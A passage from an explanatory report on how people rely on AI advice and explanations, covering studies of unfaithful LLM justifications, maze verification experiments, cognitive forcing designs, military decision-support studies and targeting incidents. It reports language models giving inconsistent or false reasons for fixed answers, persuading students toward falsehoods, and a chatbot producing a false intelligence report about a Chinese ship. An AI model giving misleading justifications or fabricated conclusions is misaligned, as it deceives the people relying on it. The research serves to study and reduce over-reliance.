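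Their examples show how freely a model's reasons can vary. In one, GPT-3.5 had to say what two carts share after they collide and stick together (the right answer was velocity). When instructed to express confidence, it wrote that it was sure because velocity is a vector quantity. When instructed to express doubt, it gave the same reason for not being completely sure. A third version gave the right answer but justified it with the false claim that velocity "is conserved in collisions".

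GPT-4o's justifications also varied for a woman who worked 28 hours a week, which would normally count against a high salary. The neutral explanation was that bonuses could make up for the short hours, while the propaganda version described them as "a strategic choice". Across both tasks, the prediction stayed the same in all three styles for 111 of 116 people, but the justification changed each time.

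Systems other than language models can also give unfaithful reasons. The forecasts in the 2006 experiment came from a formula that used only past prices, so the government subsidy given as a reason had nothing to do with them. Feature-based explanations are calculated from the program's inputs and outputs, whereas a language model can write an explanation without any such calculation. Many newer models write out steps before they answer. Those steps can influence the answer, but they may leave out other things that influenced it.

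This matters for anyone who treats length as evidence. By Bayes' rule, a long explanation should change the odds that an answer is right as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(long explanation, if right) / P(long explanation, if wrong)

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 2, and writes long explanations for 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Because the two rates are equal, a long explanation should not change a user's confidence in an answer. A user who assumes that only 45% of wrong answers get long explanations will double the odds to 3 to 1 after seeing one, and believe the answer has a 75% chance of being right.

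It may be reasonable to assume that a colleague who writes a long explanation knows the subject, because writing takes her time and she would soon run out of things to write if she knew little. A language model can quickly write a long explanation even of a subject it handles poorly. Steyvers and colleagues also suggest that training encourages length, because developers adjust models towards the responses people prefer, and people tend to prefer longer ones.

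A model's explanation can give good reasons for an answer even if it doesn't describe how the model reached it. Jones and colleagues examined questions on which students were confident and received no feedback. In conversation, the model persuaded 81% of the students it disagreed with when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. With the one-line message, it persuaded 25% and 32%. The conversations misled more students than the one-line messages did, but also corrected many more. This result was exploratory, and in two earlier experiments arguing for the truth had no such advantage on the questions students were least sure about.

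### Doubt, sources and feedback

One remedy is to have the model express doubt when its internal confidence is low. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were much less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure". The researchers had assigned these phrases regardless of the model's confidence, so they selected the cases in which the phrase happened to match it. In those cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

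Nobody in the experiment received matching phrases throughout, so this was a simulation of the remedy. People's own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, because they could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing the right one. The benefit could be larger at work, where someone who reads "I am not sure" can look the matter up or ask a colleague.

Citing sources may help too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) found in a controlled experiment that explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People over-relied less when the answers cited sources, or when a wrong explanation contained visible inconsistencies. Developers can add sources, but they have little control over whether a wrong explanation is visibly inconsistent, and such inconsistencies may be rarer in more fluent models.

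Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three other remedies with 400 people: a permanent warning about relying on the model, highlights on uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, each remedy reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after wrongly relying on the model or wrongly rejecting it. Marusich and colleagues summarise the same work more favourably, saying that permanent warnings tended to improve appropriate reliance.

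Feedback had the largest effect on reliance. Jones and colleagues assigned it at random, which none of the studies in Berger and colleagues' reanalysis had done. The model argued for the right answer in either all or none of a student's first four conversations, then for a wrong answer in the fifth. The table shows how often it persuaded students in the fifth conversation.

| | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
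|---|---|---|
| **Students learned the correct answers** | 67% | 21% |
| **Students did not** | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the difference between the two models could be due to chance. After four wrong arguments in a row, the model still persuaded nearly half the students to give up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. With feedback, most of them resisted it.

Feedback also worked for one-line messages (25% against 6%), so students didn't need explanations to benefit from it. They were learning how much to trust the model overall, much as they would from a testing record. This made them easier to mislead when a model with a perfect record made a mistake, which persuaded 67% of those who knew the record and 38% of those who didn't.

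## Maze puzzles and explanations that can be checked

The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments could learn how often a language model was right, but not whether its latest answer was right. When a program recommends an exit from a maze and draws its route there, a person can check the answer by seeing whether the route goes through a wall. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) used mazes to study when explanations help people catch errors.

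### Four exits and a highlighted route

Each maze had four possible exits, but only one connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests (83.5%). Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. Participants first practised with feedback, so they saw the AI make mistakes. They then solved either 30 easy and medium mazes or 15 hard ones without feedback. In all, 731 people took part in five experiments.

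Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route, either as a highlighted line on the maze or as written directions ("left, up, right") that they had to trace step by step. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

The table shows the paper's estimates as rates for a hypothetical person who would follow half of the wrong suggestions before each change. This assumes the estimates are differences in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of following wrong advice), because some are too large to be percentages.

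| Change | Maze | People | Wrong advice followed (was 50%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Highlighted route added** | Easy | 170 | 46% | 10–84% |
| **Highlighted route added** | Medium | 170 | 29% | 11–58% |
| **Highlighted route added** | Hard | 170 | 15% | 6–29% |
| **Highlighted route instead of directions** | Medium | 170 | 16% | 6–36% |
| **Highlighted route instead of directions** | Hard | 170 | 16% | 7–33% |
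| **Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent** | Hard | 114 | 28% | 19–40% |

The highlighted route clearly helped only on hard mazes, compared with no explanation. Easy mazes left little over-reliance to reduce. By the same estimates, a person who followed half of the wrong suggestions on medium mazes would follow only about 2% on easy ones, even without an explanation. Written directions made no measurable difference at any difficulty.

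The bonus experiment repeated the comparison on hard mazes with new participants, and the highlighted route reduced over-reliance again. The evidence on written directions is a little weaker because the researchers didn't assign the two formats at random. They recruited the group that got written directions later and compared it with people from the first experiment.

They also tried to make the errors impossible to miss. In one version the line stopped at the wall, and in another it continued past the wall in blue. None of the 15 people who saw the blue line followed a wrong suggestion. But each person received only three wrong suggestions, so if the true rate of following them were 6%, a group this size would still follow none about one time in 16.

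### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by costs and benefits. People check advice when they expect to gain more from catching an error than the check costs them in effort. In symbols, a person should check if

w × (V − s) > c

Here *w* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *V* is the value of a right answer, *s* is the effort of solving the problem after rejecting the advice, and *c* is the effort of checking. The formula assumes that checking always exposes any error and that the person can then find the right answer.

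Suppose that a right answer is worth 100 cents, the AI is wrong one time in five, and following a highlighted route takes 5 cents' worth of effort. Solving the maze unaided takes 40 cents' worth of effort if it is hard and 3 if it is easy. These invented figures give the following average gains, in cents:

| What the person does | Hard maze | Easy maze |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the suggestion** | 80 | 80 |
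| **Solves the maze alone** | 60 | 97 |
| **Checks the route, and solves the maze if the route fails** | 87 | 94 |

She does best by checking the route on the hard maze, and by ignoring it and solving the maze herself on the easy one. If the hard maze came without a route, she would do best to accept the suggestion, even though some suggestions are wrong. Written directions that took 25 cents' worth of effort to trace wouldn't change that, because checking them would leave her with only 67 cents.

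The formula also predicts that people will stop checking very accurate systems. If the AI were wrong only one time in 50, a check on the hard maze would gain 1.2 cents on average but still cost 5 cents. Time pressure, such as officers face in targeting, has a similar effect because each check uses up time they have little of.

In a fifth experiment, the researchers measured how much people value an explanation. They offered 76 participants 100 credits to solve a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits to solve it with an explanation as well. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. Both differences were in the direction the account predicts, but the sums were tiny, since 19 credits were worth about two cents.

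The effects of pay and difficulty support the idea that people weigh up whether to check. The blue line supports it less, because people can notice the line without deciding to check anything.

Explanations as easy to check as the highlighted route are rare. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos said that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to check than doing the task, and that "maybe we need to build some."

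### Fok and Weld on verification

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. It compares the maze to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding such a colouring may take an enormous search, but anyone can check one by looking at each link once.

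Even a very inaccurate AI can help people who can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right 10% of the time advising a person who is right 80% of the time alone. If she can tell which of the AI's answers are right, she accepts those and answers the other 90% of cases herself with her usual 80% accuracy. Her overall accuracy is then 10% + (80% × 90%) = 82%.

Feature scores, like the heatmaps on the CVs, usually don't let people check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanations made this possible. In all five cases where they did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without the explanation.

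The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, and some cases were open to judgement. For example, they counted written reasons as verifiable for trivia questions but not for logic problems.

Verification also has to be easier than doing the task. Fok and Weld's example of a checkable explanation is a highlighted sentence containing Einstein's birthplace. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested highlighted answers of this kind in Wikipedia passages before they turned to mazes, but stopped early because no large effect was emerging. Many participants could find the answer by skimming the text. The researchers then reasonably chose a task better suited to their theory, but their positive results therefore come from unusually favourable conditions.

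The authors also question the usual definition of over-reliance, which always treats following wrong advice as a mistake. They prefer to ask whether the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better than she would.

Part of their argument comes from research on human groups, in which a member who has solved a maths puzzle can convince the others if they can recognise the solution as correct. A checkable explanation should therefore also narrow the gap between reliance on human and machine advice, since a route that goes through a wall is wrong whether a person or a machine drew it. The maze experiments had no human adviser, so they can't test this.

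### Reasons for doubt that fall short of proof

Many explanations can reveal a weakness in the reasoning without showing that the answer is wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung. Its reasoning is clearly flawed, but the patient may still have cancer.

They doubt that such explanations often help. Many wrong answers come with plausible reasons, so the reader doesn't notice the mistake. Right answers sometimes come with bad reasons, and the reader may then reject the answers. Even if she doesn't reject them, she has to work out the case herself. The maze experiments were designed to avoid giving bad reasons for right answers, so the AI never drew an impossible route to the right exit.

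But people can still use a doubtful reason to decide which answers to check more carefully. Suppose an AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and gives obviously flawed reasons for 12 of each. If a doctor rejects all 24 answers with flawed reasons, she discards 12 right answers along with 12 wrong ones. If she instead investigates those 24 properly, she can catch 12 of the 20 errors by checking about a quarter of the cases. The flaw raises *w* in the formula from 20% to 50%, which may justify a check that would otherwise not be worthwhile.

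Fok and Weld's condition therefore seems too strict when people can check another way, such as with a second scan or a biopsy. It is more persuasive for a judge predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend, because no further test can settle the question in time.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) raises a related difficulty. People who can solve a problem themselves don't need the explanation. The people likely to use a language model's explanations know enough to follow the reasoning but not enough to verify the answer. They may have to judge the answer by the reasons given, which makes them vulnerable to reasons that are plausible but wrong.

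### Source passages and written justifications

Newer experiments have tested checkable evidence on tasks closer to ordinary work. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge whether an AI had correctly extracted facts from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the AI's answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three passages most relevant to each answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation.

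| Participants could consult | Time per correct judgement | Correct judgements | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The full article** | 46 seconds | 85.7% | about 26% |
| **Three passages** | 33 seconds | 83.1% | about 19% |
| **A written explanation** | 25 seconds | 80.8% | about 60% |

The last column follows from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the groups differed very widely in how many errors they caught. People with explanations also accepted nearly every right answer, which kept their overall accuracy up. People who saw the passages checked answers better and still saved time, but they also rejected more of the right answers.

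These results fit Fok and Weld's argument, with one reservation. The researchers told participants that a second AI would explain whether it thought each answer was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer it was given. An AI instructed to look for mistakes might have been more useful.

Written explanations did less harm in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, with two evidence documents available at a click. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Adding an explanation of the verdict, or of the AI's uncertainty, made no significant difference to either figure.

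Among people who got no explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got explanations. People seem to have used the explanations in place of some of the reading, but they did not rely measurably more on wrong verdicts. So the extra over-reliance that fluent explanations caused in other experiments may not appear when the evidence is easy to access.

Across all groups, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In an earlier experiment where people had to follow links to outside sources, they clicked at least one link only 22–28% of the time. The tasks differed, but the contrast is consistent with the idea that convenience makes people check more.

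Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence itself improved decisions. Some participants judged the evidence by its appearance. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and a few people took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

A language model's justification may be no easier to check than the problem itself. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 students to judge a model's answers to competition maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. They could judge most answers unaided, so the result resembles that for the easy mazes, although the sample is tiny.

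The same researchers ran a larger test with other language models as judges. Justifications from more accurate models tended to be less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because those models' wrong answers looked more convincing. Outside information helped, such as a fact-check or a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem. Rewording the justifications or adding suitable expressions of confidence didn't help. It is still uncertain whether people would benefit as much as the judging models did.

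An explanation's layout can also matter, as it did with the highlighted route. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people found errors in a language model's reasoning more accurately when they could explore the steps interactively. They did best with a format called iGraph, which also helped them identify the step where the reasoning failed.

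### Making people think first

Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. In one design, people answered before they saw the AI's suggestion and explanation. In another, they had to click to see them, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds. Other participants saw an explanation immediately or had no AI.

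| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Found the right ingredient, all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Found the right ingredient, AI wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but barely changed total accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so these figures imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with the forcing designs, compared with 72% when they saw the explanation at once. When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting or clicking.

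These designs also have drawbacks. Waiting adds half a minute to every decision, and people who answer first have to do much of the work themselves. Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. The evidence for a trade-off between liking and performance comes mainly from a correlation, in which people who liked the system less did better when it was wrong.

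On the full task of choosing both the ingredient to remove and its replacement, the forcing designs gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, the designs raised these people's success from 2% to 11%. Everyone else's success rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

More recent work casts doubt on how widely that pattern holds. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed data from 242 people who had judged loan or job applications. When the AI was wrong and unsure, explaining the individual case, rather than how the AI worked in general, reduced over-reliance among people low in need for cognition and increased it among people high in it. This finding rests on only 133 decisions and is marginal (p = 0.041), and the rates in the paper's text are far lower than its regression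 implies. In the job study, people saw explanations only if they asked for them, and no type of explanation significantly reduced over-reliance, which is weak support for a design that only makes people click to see an explanation.

*Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between people high and low in need for cognition in a loan experiment with 288 participants. The paper also cites several studies warning that when people answer before seeing the AI's advice, any improvement may come from agreeing more with the AI afterwards, even when it is wrong, rather than from thinking harder.

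Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to check only in the few cases where checking is likely to improve the decision. This would take less of their time and irritate them less, but the system would need a way to identify those cases, such as reliable estimates of its own uncertainty.

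## Defence studies in which people discounted machine advice

Some people may never see an AI's advice if they have to click to reveal it. Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019) met this problem in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, a study by the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of California, Santa Barbara. Players in their experiment could see a program's advice by moving the mouse over a panel, but in most rounds they did not act on it.

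### The Dining Guru

The researchers recruited 529 people online for a game in which three diners repeatedly eat together and split the bill equally. Each orders a cheap hotdog or an expensive lobster. The table shows the points a player earns in one round.

| | Player orders hotdog | Player orders lobster |
|---|---|---|
| **Both others order hotdog** | 20.00 | 24.00 |
| **One other orders hotdog** | 12.00 | 17.14 |
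| **Neither orders hotdog** | 8.57 | 13.33 |

Lobster always scores more in the current round, but the other two diners, both simulated, tended to copy the player's previous order. If they had copied it perfectly, a player who always ordered hotdogs would have averaged about 20 points a round, and one who always ordered lobster about 13. They copied imperfectly, and differently in each of three games, so players had to work out which dish would score more overall.

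An adviser called the Dining Guru estimated how often the other players copied, and it recommended a dish. Some players also saw a bar chart of the points they could expect from each dish. The program worked automatically for some players, while others had to enter their own estimates first. In some versions, the researchers also added errors to the calculations.

The Army Research Laboratory's *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019) overstates how good the advice was. The version without added errors had little information in the early rounds, and 78% of its recommendations were optimal. The figure was 68% and 60% for the other two versions, and 59% for the players' own choices. An average player would have done no worse by following even the worst version.

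James Schaffer told the Army Research Laboratory that two-thirds of players' decisions "disagreed with the AI". Players followed the advice 33% of the time on average, but that rate is too low to reflect disagreement alone. With only two dishes to choose from, a player who never looked at the advice would still have ordered the recommended one about half the time. The researchers seem to have counted rounds in which a player didn't open the advice as rounds in which she didn't follow it. If so, many of the decisions counted as disagreement were made by players who hadn't read the advice.

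Overall, the bar chart did not change how often players followed the advice. It raised the rate only among the quarter of players who said they were least familiar with such games, from about 30% to about 40%. The chart sat directly above the recommendation, so players who never opened the advice probably never saw the chart.

Schaffer and colleagues tested players during the second game on what the other diners were doing. Among the quarter who claimed the most familiarity, those with the chart knew less. The researchers call this automation bias, but they also suggest that the chart gave these players too much to take in. The second explanation fits the results better, because these players didn't follow the advice more often and so can't have been repeating more of its errors.

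### People who felt like experts

Players who claimed more familiarity followed the advice less, by about seven percentage points for each standard deviation of claimed familiarity. But they also reported trusting the Dining Guru more. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that the players were being polite in the questionnaire, or that they thought the program was good but believed they could do better.

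They had little reason to believe that, because they scored lower on a test of the rules (the correlation between claimed familiarity and test score was −0.30) and played slightly worse. Claimed familiarity accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how well people played.

Careless answering could also explain these results. The researchers measured familiarity and trust by asking people how far they agreed with three statements. Someone who clicked "agree" without much thought would appear both familiar with the game and trusting, and would probably also do badly on the test and not open the advice. The researchers removed people who gave the same answer to every question, but may have kept other inattentive players. They paid $3.00 for finishing and report no bonus for playing well, so players had little reason to make an effort.

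In *The Devil You Don't Know*, Hood (2023) randomly assigned which participants would feel like experts, a method that can separate the effect of that feeling from carelessness. Hood ran two online experiments, with 103 and 157 participants, as part of a fellowship at the US National Intelligence University. Participants played film executives who looked at posters for imaginary films and decided whether to begin production, with recommendations from an AI agent called Artemis. They earned five cents each time they agreed with popular opinion.

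Before starting, participants read tips about posters and took a test, but only half received tips that helped with the test. In the first experiment, those who received helpful tips rated their expertise at 5.14 out of 7, and the others rated theirs at 1.60, although hardly any participants had worked in film production.

Hood also varied whether Artemis kept the same format after the practice round or switched, for example from "likely" to "a 75-percent probability". The table shows the average number of recommendations people accepted.

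| | Same format | Format changed |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment, felt expert** | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| **First experiment, felt inexpert** | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| **Second experiment, felt expert** | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| **Second experiment, felt inexpert** | 3.9 | 4.5 |

People who felt they lacked expertise accepted more advice when the format changed, while people who felt expert hardly reacted. Hood suggests that the unfamiliar format drew the first group's attention to advice they already felt they needed. The evidence for this difference is modest, with p = 0.07 in the first experiment and 0.046 in the second. In the first experiment, Artemis only recommended starting production, so people who simply liked the posters would have appeared to follow its advice.

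Feeling expert didn't consistently make people discount the program. Those who felt expert accepted about half a recommendation fewer than others in the first experiment, but about the same number in the second (p = 0.54). This weakens the case that overconfidence explains the Dining Guru results. But a few minutes of flattery may have less effect than a belief held for years.

### Choosing how much explanation to see

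Hood ran two more experiments with professionals. In the first, 75 analysts with experience of satellite imagery counted four-door saloon cars in four blurry images. Some saw only the AI agent's count. Others saw a table of six statistical models, each with its own count, and had to find the model with the lowest fit statistics.

The 47 analysts who finished made an average error of 3.9 cars with the table and 6.1 without it (p = 0.03). That is a large improvement, but the table can't have helped them check the count because it didn't show which vehicles the program had counted. Coloured outlines on the image would have shown this. The program was simulated, and its counts were random numbers centred on the right answer.

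Hood suggests that people with the table worked harder, although they didn't spend measurably longer on the task. Seeing the models disagree may have helped instead, since a single number hides that uncertainty. In the example participants saw, the six counts ranged from 4 to 26, which would give anyone a reason to count the cars themselves.

The participants in the second experiment were 124 current and former analysts and editors from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. They counted spelling and grammar mistakes in short texts. Everyone learned about both formats. Half could choose between them, and the rest had to use the one they were given.

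| | Finished the task | Average error, count only | Average error, table |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Could choose** | 55 of 62 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| **Could not choose** | 28 of 62 | 4.8 | 3.0 |

People who could choose a format did about as well, whichever they picked, as those whom Hood had assigned the table. Of the 55 choosers who finished, 38 picked the bare count. Designers can therefore expect many experienced people to turn down an optional detailed explanation.

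The strongest result is the effect on engagement, with 89% of people finishing when they had a choice and 45% when they didn't. But the group without a choice knew that another format existed and that they couldn't have it. In the car experiment, where nobody heard of an alternative, 63% finished. The tasks differed, but some of the gap may come from annoyance at being refused a choice rather than from the benefits of having one.

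The dropouts also weaken the accuracy results. More than half of the group without a choice left, so the comparison is between nearly all of one group and the 28 most persistent members of the other. Those 28 were split across two cells, with only 14 people in each.

Participants who could choose said they had relied more on the AI agent (4.12 against 3.08 on a seven-point scale), but the experiment did not detect that their answers were any closer to the agent's counts. Closeness is also a weak measure of reliance because, without analysts' initial answers for comparison, an accurate count they made themselves can look like reliance on the agent.

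These professionals had an average of eight years' experience in the car experiment and nearly 15 in the text experiment. Neither experiment included novices, so Hood's comparison of experts and non-experts rests entirely on the film posters, where the expertise was make-believe.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a study funded by the Australian Army, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues examined decisions about lethal force. Each of 81 trainee officers played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remotely controlled weapon. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared near the patrol, and could click to shoot or let the clip run. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

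Some clips had labels that imitated the output of a vision AI, a program that draws boxes around objects on a screen and names them. The labels didn't recommend shooting or explain how the program had identified anything. In each series of clips, a third had correct labels, a third had incorrect ones and a third had none.

The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often trainees decided correctly. In one series, the stranger held either a rifle or a camera, and which one it was made a very large difference. The percentages of correct decisions below are calculated from the paper's regression, averaging over the stranger's clothing.

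| | Wrong label | Right label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rifle, clear footage** | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| **Camera, clear footage** | 27% | 29% | 32% |
| **Rifle, blurred footage** | 87% | 84% | 73% |
| **Camera, blurred footage** | 20% | 16% | 9% |

In the camera clips, the correct decision was not to shoot, but trainees shot the person about 70% of the time even in clear footage. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a fuller report of the same experiments, suggests that the camera's unusual shape misled them. The trainees relied on their own judgement of what they saw in these clips, and it was usually wrong.

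The first 54 participants saw clear footage, and the researchers suspected that they could see too well to need the labels. The researchers therefore ran a second round with 27 new participants and blurred footage. Blurring didn't produce a significant effect either. The largest difference was that trainees did better with any label, right or wrong, than with none, but this could be due to chance.

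Dobos and colleagues conclude that the labels had negligible influence, but their data don't support so strong a claim. A rough calculation from the standard errors for the clear rifle-and-camera clips suggests that a trainee who would decide correctly half the time with wrong labels could do so anywhere between 36% and 70% of the time with right ones. The regression also assumed that labels had the same effect on the odds whatever the stranger was holding, so it could have missed a benefit that occurred only with the camera.

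Ignoring the labels may also have been sensible, since half of them were wrong and the researchers had warned participants that labels could be wrong. Dobos and colleagues think participants may have ignored the labels partly because of this warning and partly because people tend to prefer what they see for themselves to second-hand information.

The experiment recorded where trainees aimed and when they clicked, but not where they looked. So the data can't show whether a trainee who fired had read the label "camera" and doubted it, or had watched the stranger's hands and never noticed the label. A trainee who doubted the label needs evidence that the labels are reliable, while one who missed it might just need it somewhere else on the screen.

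### What senior officers say they would trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about using AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad. He used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly and independently vary several features of a hypothetical product and ask people to judge each version. This lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's judgements.

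The officers trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, left people some control and was subject to international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. All these factors concern how people would use and supervise the system, while an explanation would give the basis for a particular piece of advice.

Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but the officers only had to state an opinion. He acknowledges that trust in AI may be partly performative, and that military culture is likely to encourage officers to give the answers their leaders favour. A conjoint experiment reduces this pressure a little, because an officer who rates a system poorly doesn't have to reveal which feature he disliked.

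What people say about trust and reliance can differ from what they do. Players who claimed the most familiarity with the game tended to report the most trust in the Dining Guru, but they followed its advice least. Hood's analysts said they relied more on the program when they could choose its format, but their reliance did not measurably increase. A survey alone would have been misleading in both cases.

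Lushenko argues that his results contradict claims that service members uncritically defer to machines. The results do show that officers distinguish between systems when they have time to consider them. But officers with careful opinions about oversight can still approve whatever appears on the screen during a crisis. Distrust could instead prolong the approval of targets, as Lushenko warns in *Trust but Verify*, the Modern War Institute's account of the survey for military readers. To find out how officers would act, researchers would have to give them advice during a simulated crisis and record what they did with it.

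### Unread explanations and the missing human adviser

An explanation can have no average effect because nobody reads it, or because people read it and remain unconvinced. In its simplest form, the relation is:

average effect = share who read it × effect on those who read it

Suppose an explanation makes readers 25 percentage points more likely to follow advice. If 40% of people read it, the average effect is 10 points. If only 8% read it, the average effect is two points, which most experiments would miss, and improving the explanation would do little. Ostinelli and colleagues found that merely knowing an explanation is available can also affect people who never open it, which this calculation leaves out.

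Researchers could solve this by showing the explanation automatically to a random half of participants and letting the others choose whether to open it. Schaffer and colleagues already recorded when players asked for advice, so their game would need only a small change. Analysing only the people who read the explanation wouldn't solve the problem, because those people chose to read it and may differ from the rest.

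People who read the advice may reject it because they have a low opinion of the adviser or because they are confident in their own judgement. Such confidence need not involve any prejudice against machines. Comparing the machine with a human adviser who gives the same advice would help to separate these motives. If players followed the human just as rarely, confidence in their own judgement would be the likelier cause. If they followed the human much more often, the cause would have more to do with the machine.

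These studies had no human adviser, so they cannot measure whether people rely differently on human and machine advice. The strike experiments with Israeli soldiers did include a human adviser, as did the aircraft experiment, in which cadets often appeared to reject correct advice.

The best remedy depends on whether people doubt the program or overrate themselves. Schaffer and colleagues found no sign that players who claimed the most familiarity used the Dining Guru more when they had to enter their own estimates. They suggest appealing to emotion, or telling people how they compare with their peers. An emotional appeal might persuade people to follow a program more often, but it would work equally well for the version that was right 60% of the time and the one that was right 78%. Showing players their own score beside the program's would be more useful.

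## Explanations in military targeting practice

### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays them to the crew. Kahn and colleagues describe the crew as rejecting a correct identification, but the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, suggests that Aegis never labelled the plane as civilian. The system recorded the plane climbing and sending the kind of code airliners send, while crew members told the captain that it was descending and sending a military code.

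The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left, because an operator's equipment was still querying that spot. The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. The investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted what people read on their screens. The display also contributed to the mistake, because the large screens showed an aircraft's position but not its altitude. To tell whether it was climbing, someone had to read a number off a small panel, remember it and compare it with the next one. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

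The Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003 made the opposite mistake. On 23 March a battery's software classified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the software's criteria were too broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as it turned. Ten days later, Patriots killed an American pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

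Different details might have helped in each case. An arrow showing that the airliner was climbing would have shown the crew of the Vincennes their mistake almost at a glance. The Patriot crew could have seen the software's reasons (a fast object, coming down towards the radar) and found them convincing, because the Tornado did fit the criteria, so they needed to know how many harmless objects also fitted them.

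### A Chinese ship and a false report

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the episode for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous people familiar with it. The Pentagon did not comment.

An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. According to Schuler (*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize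 Chinese ship* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

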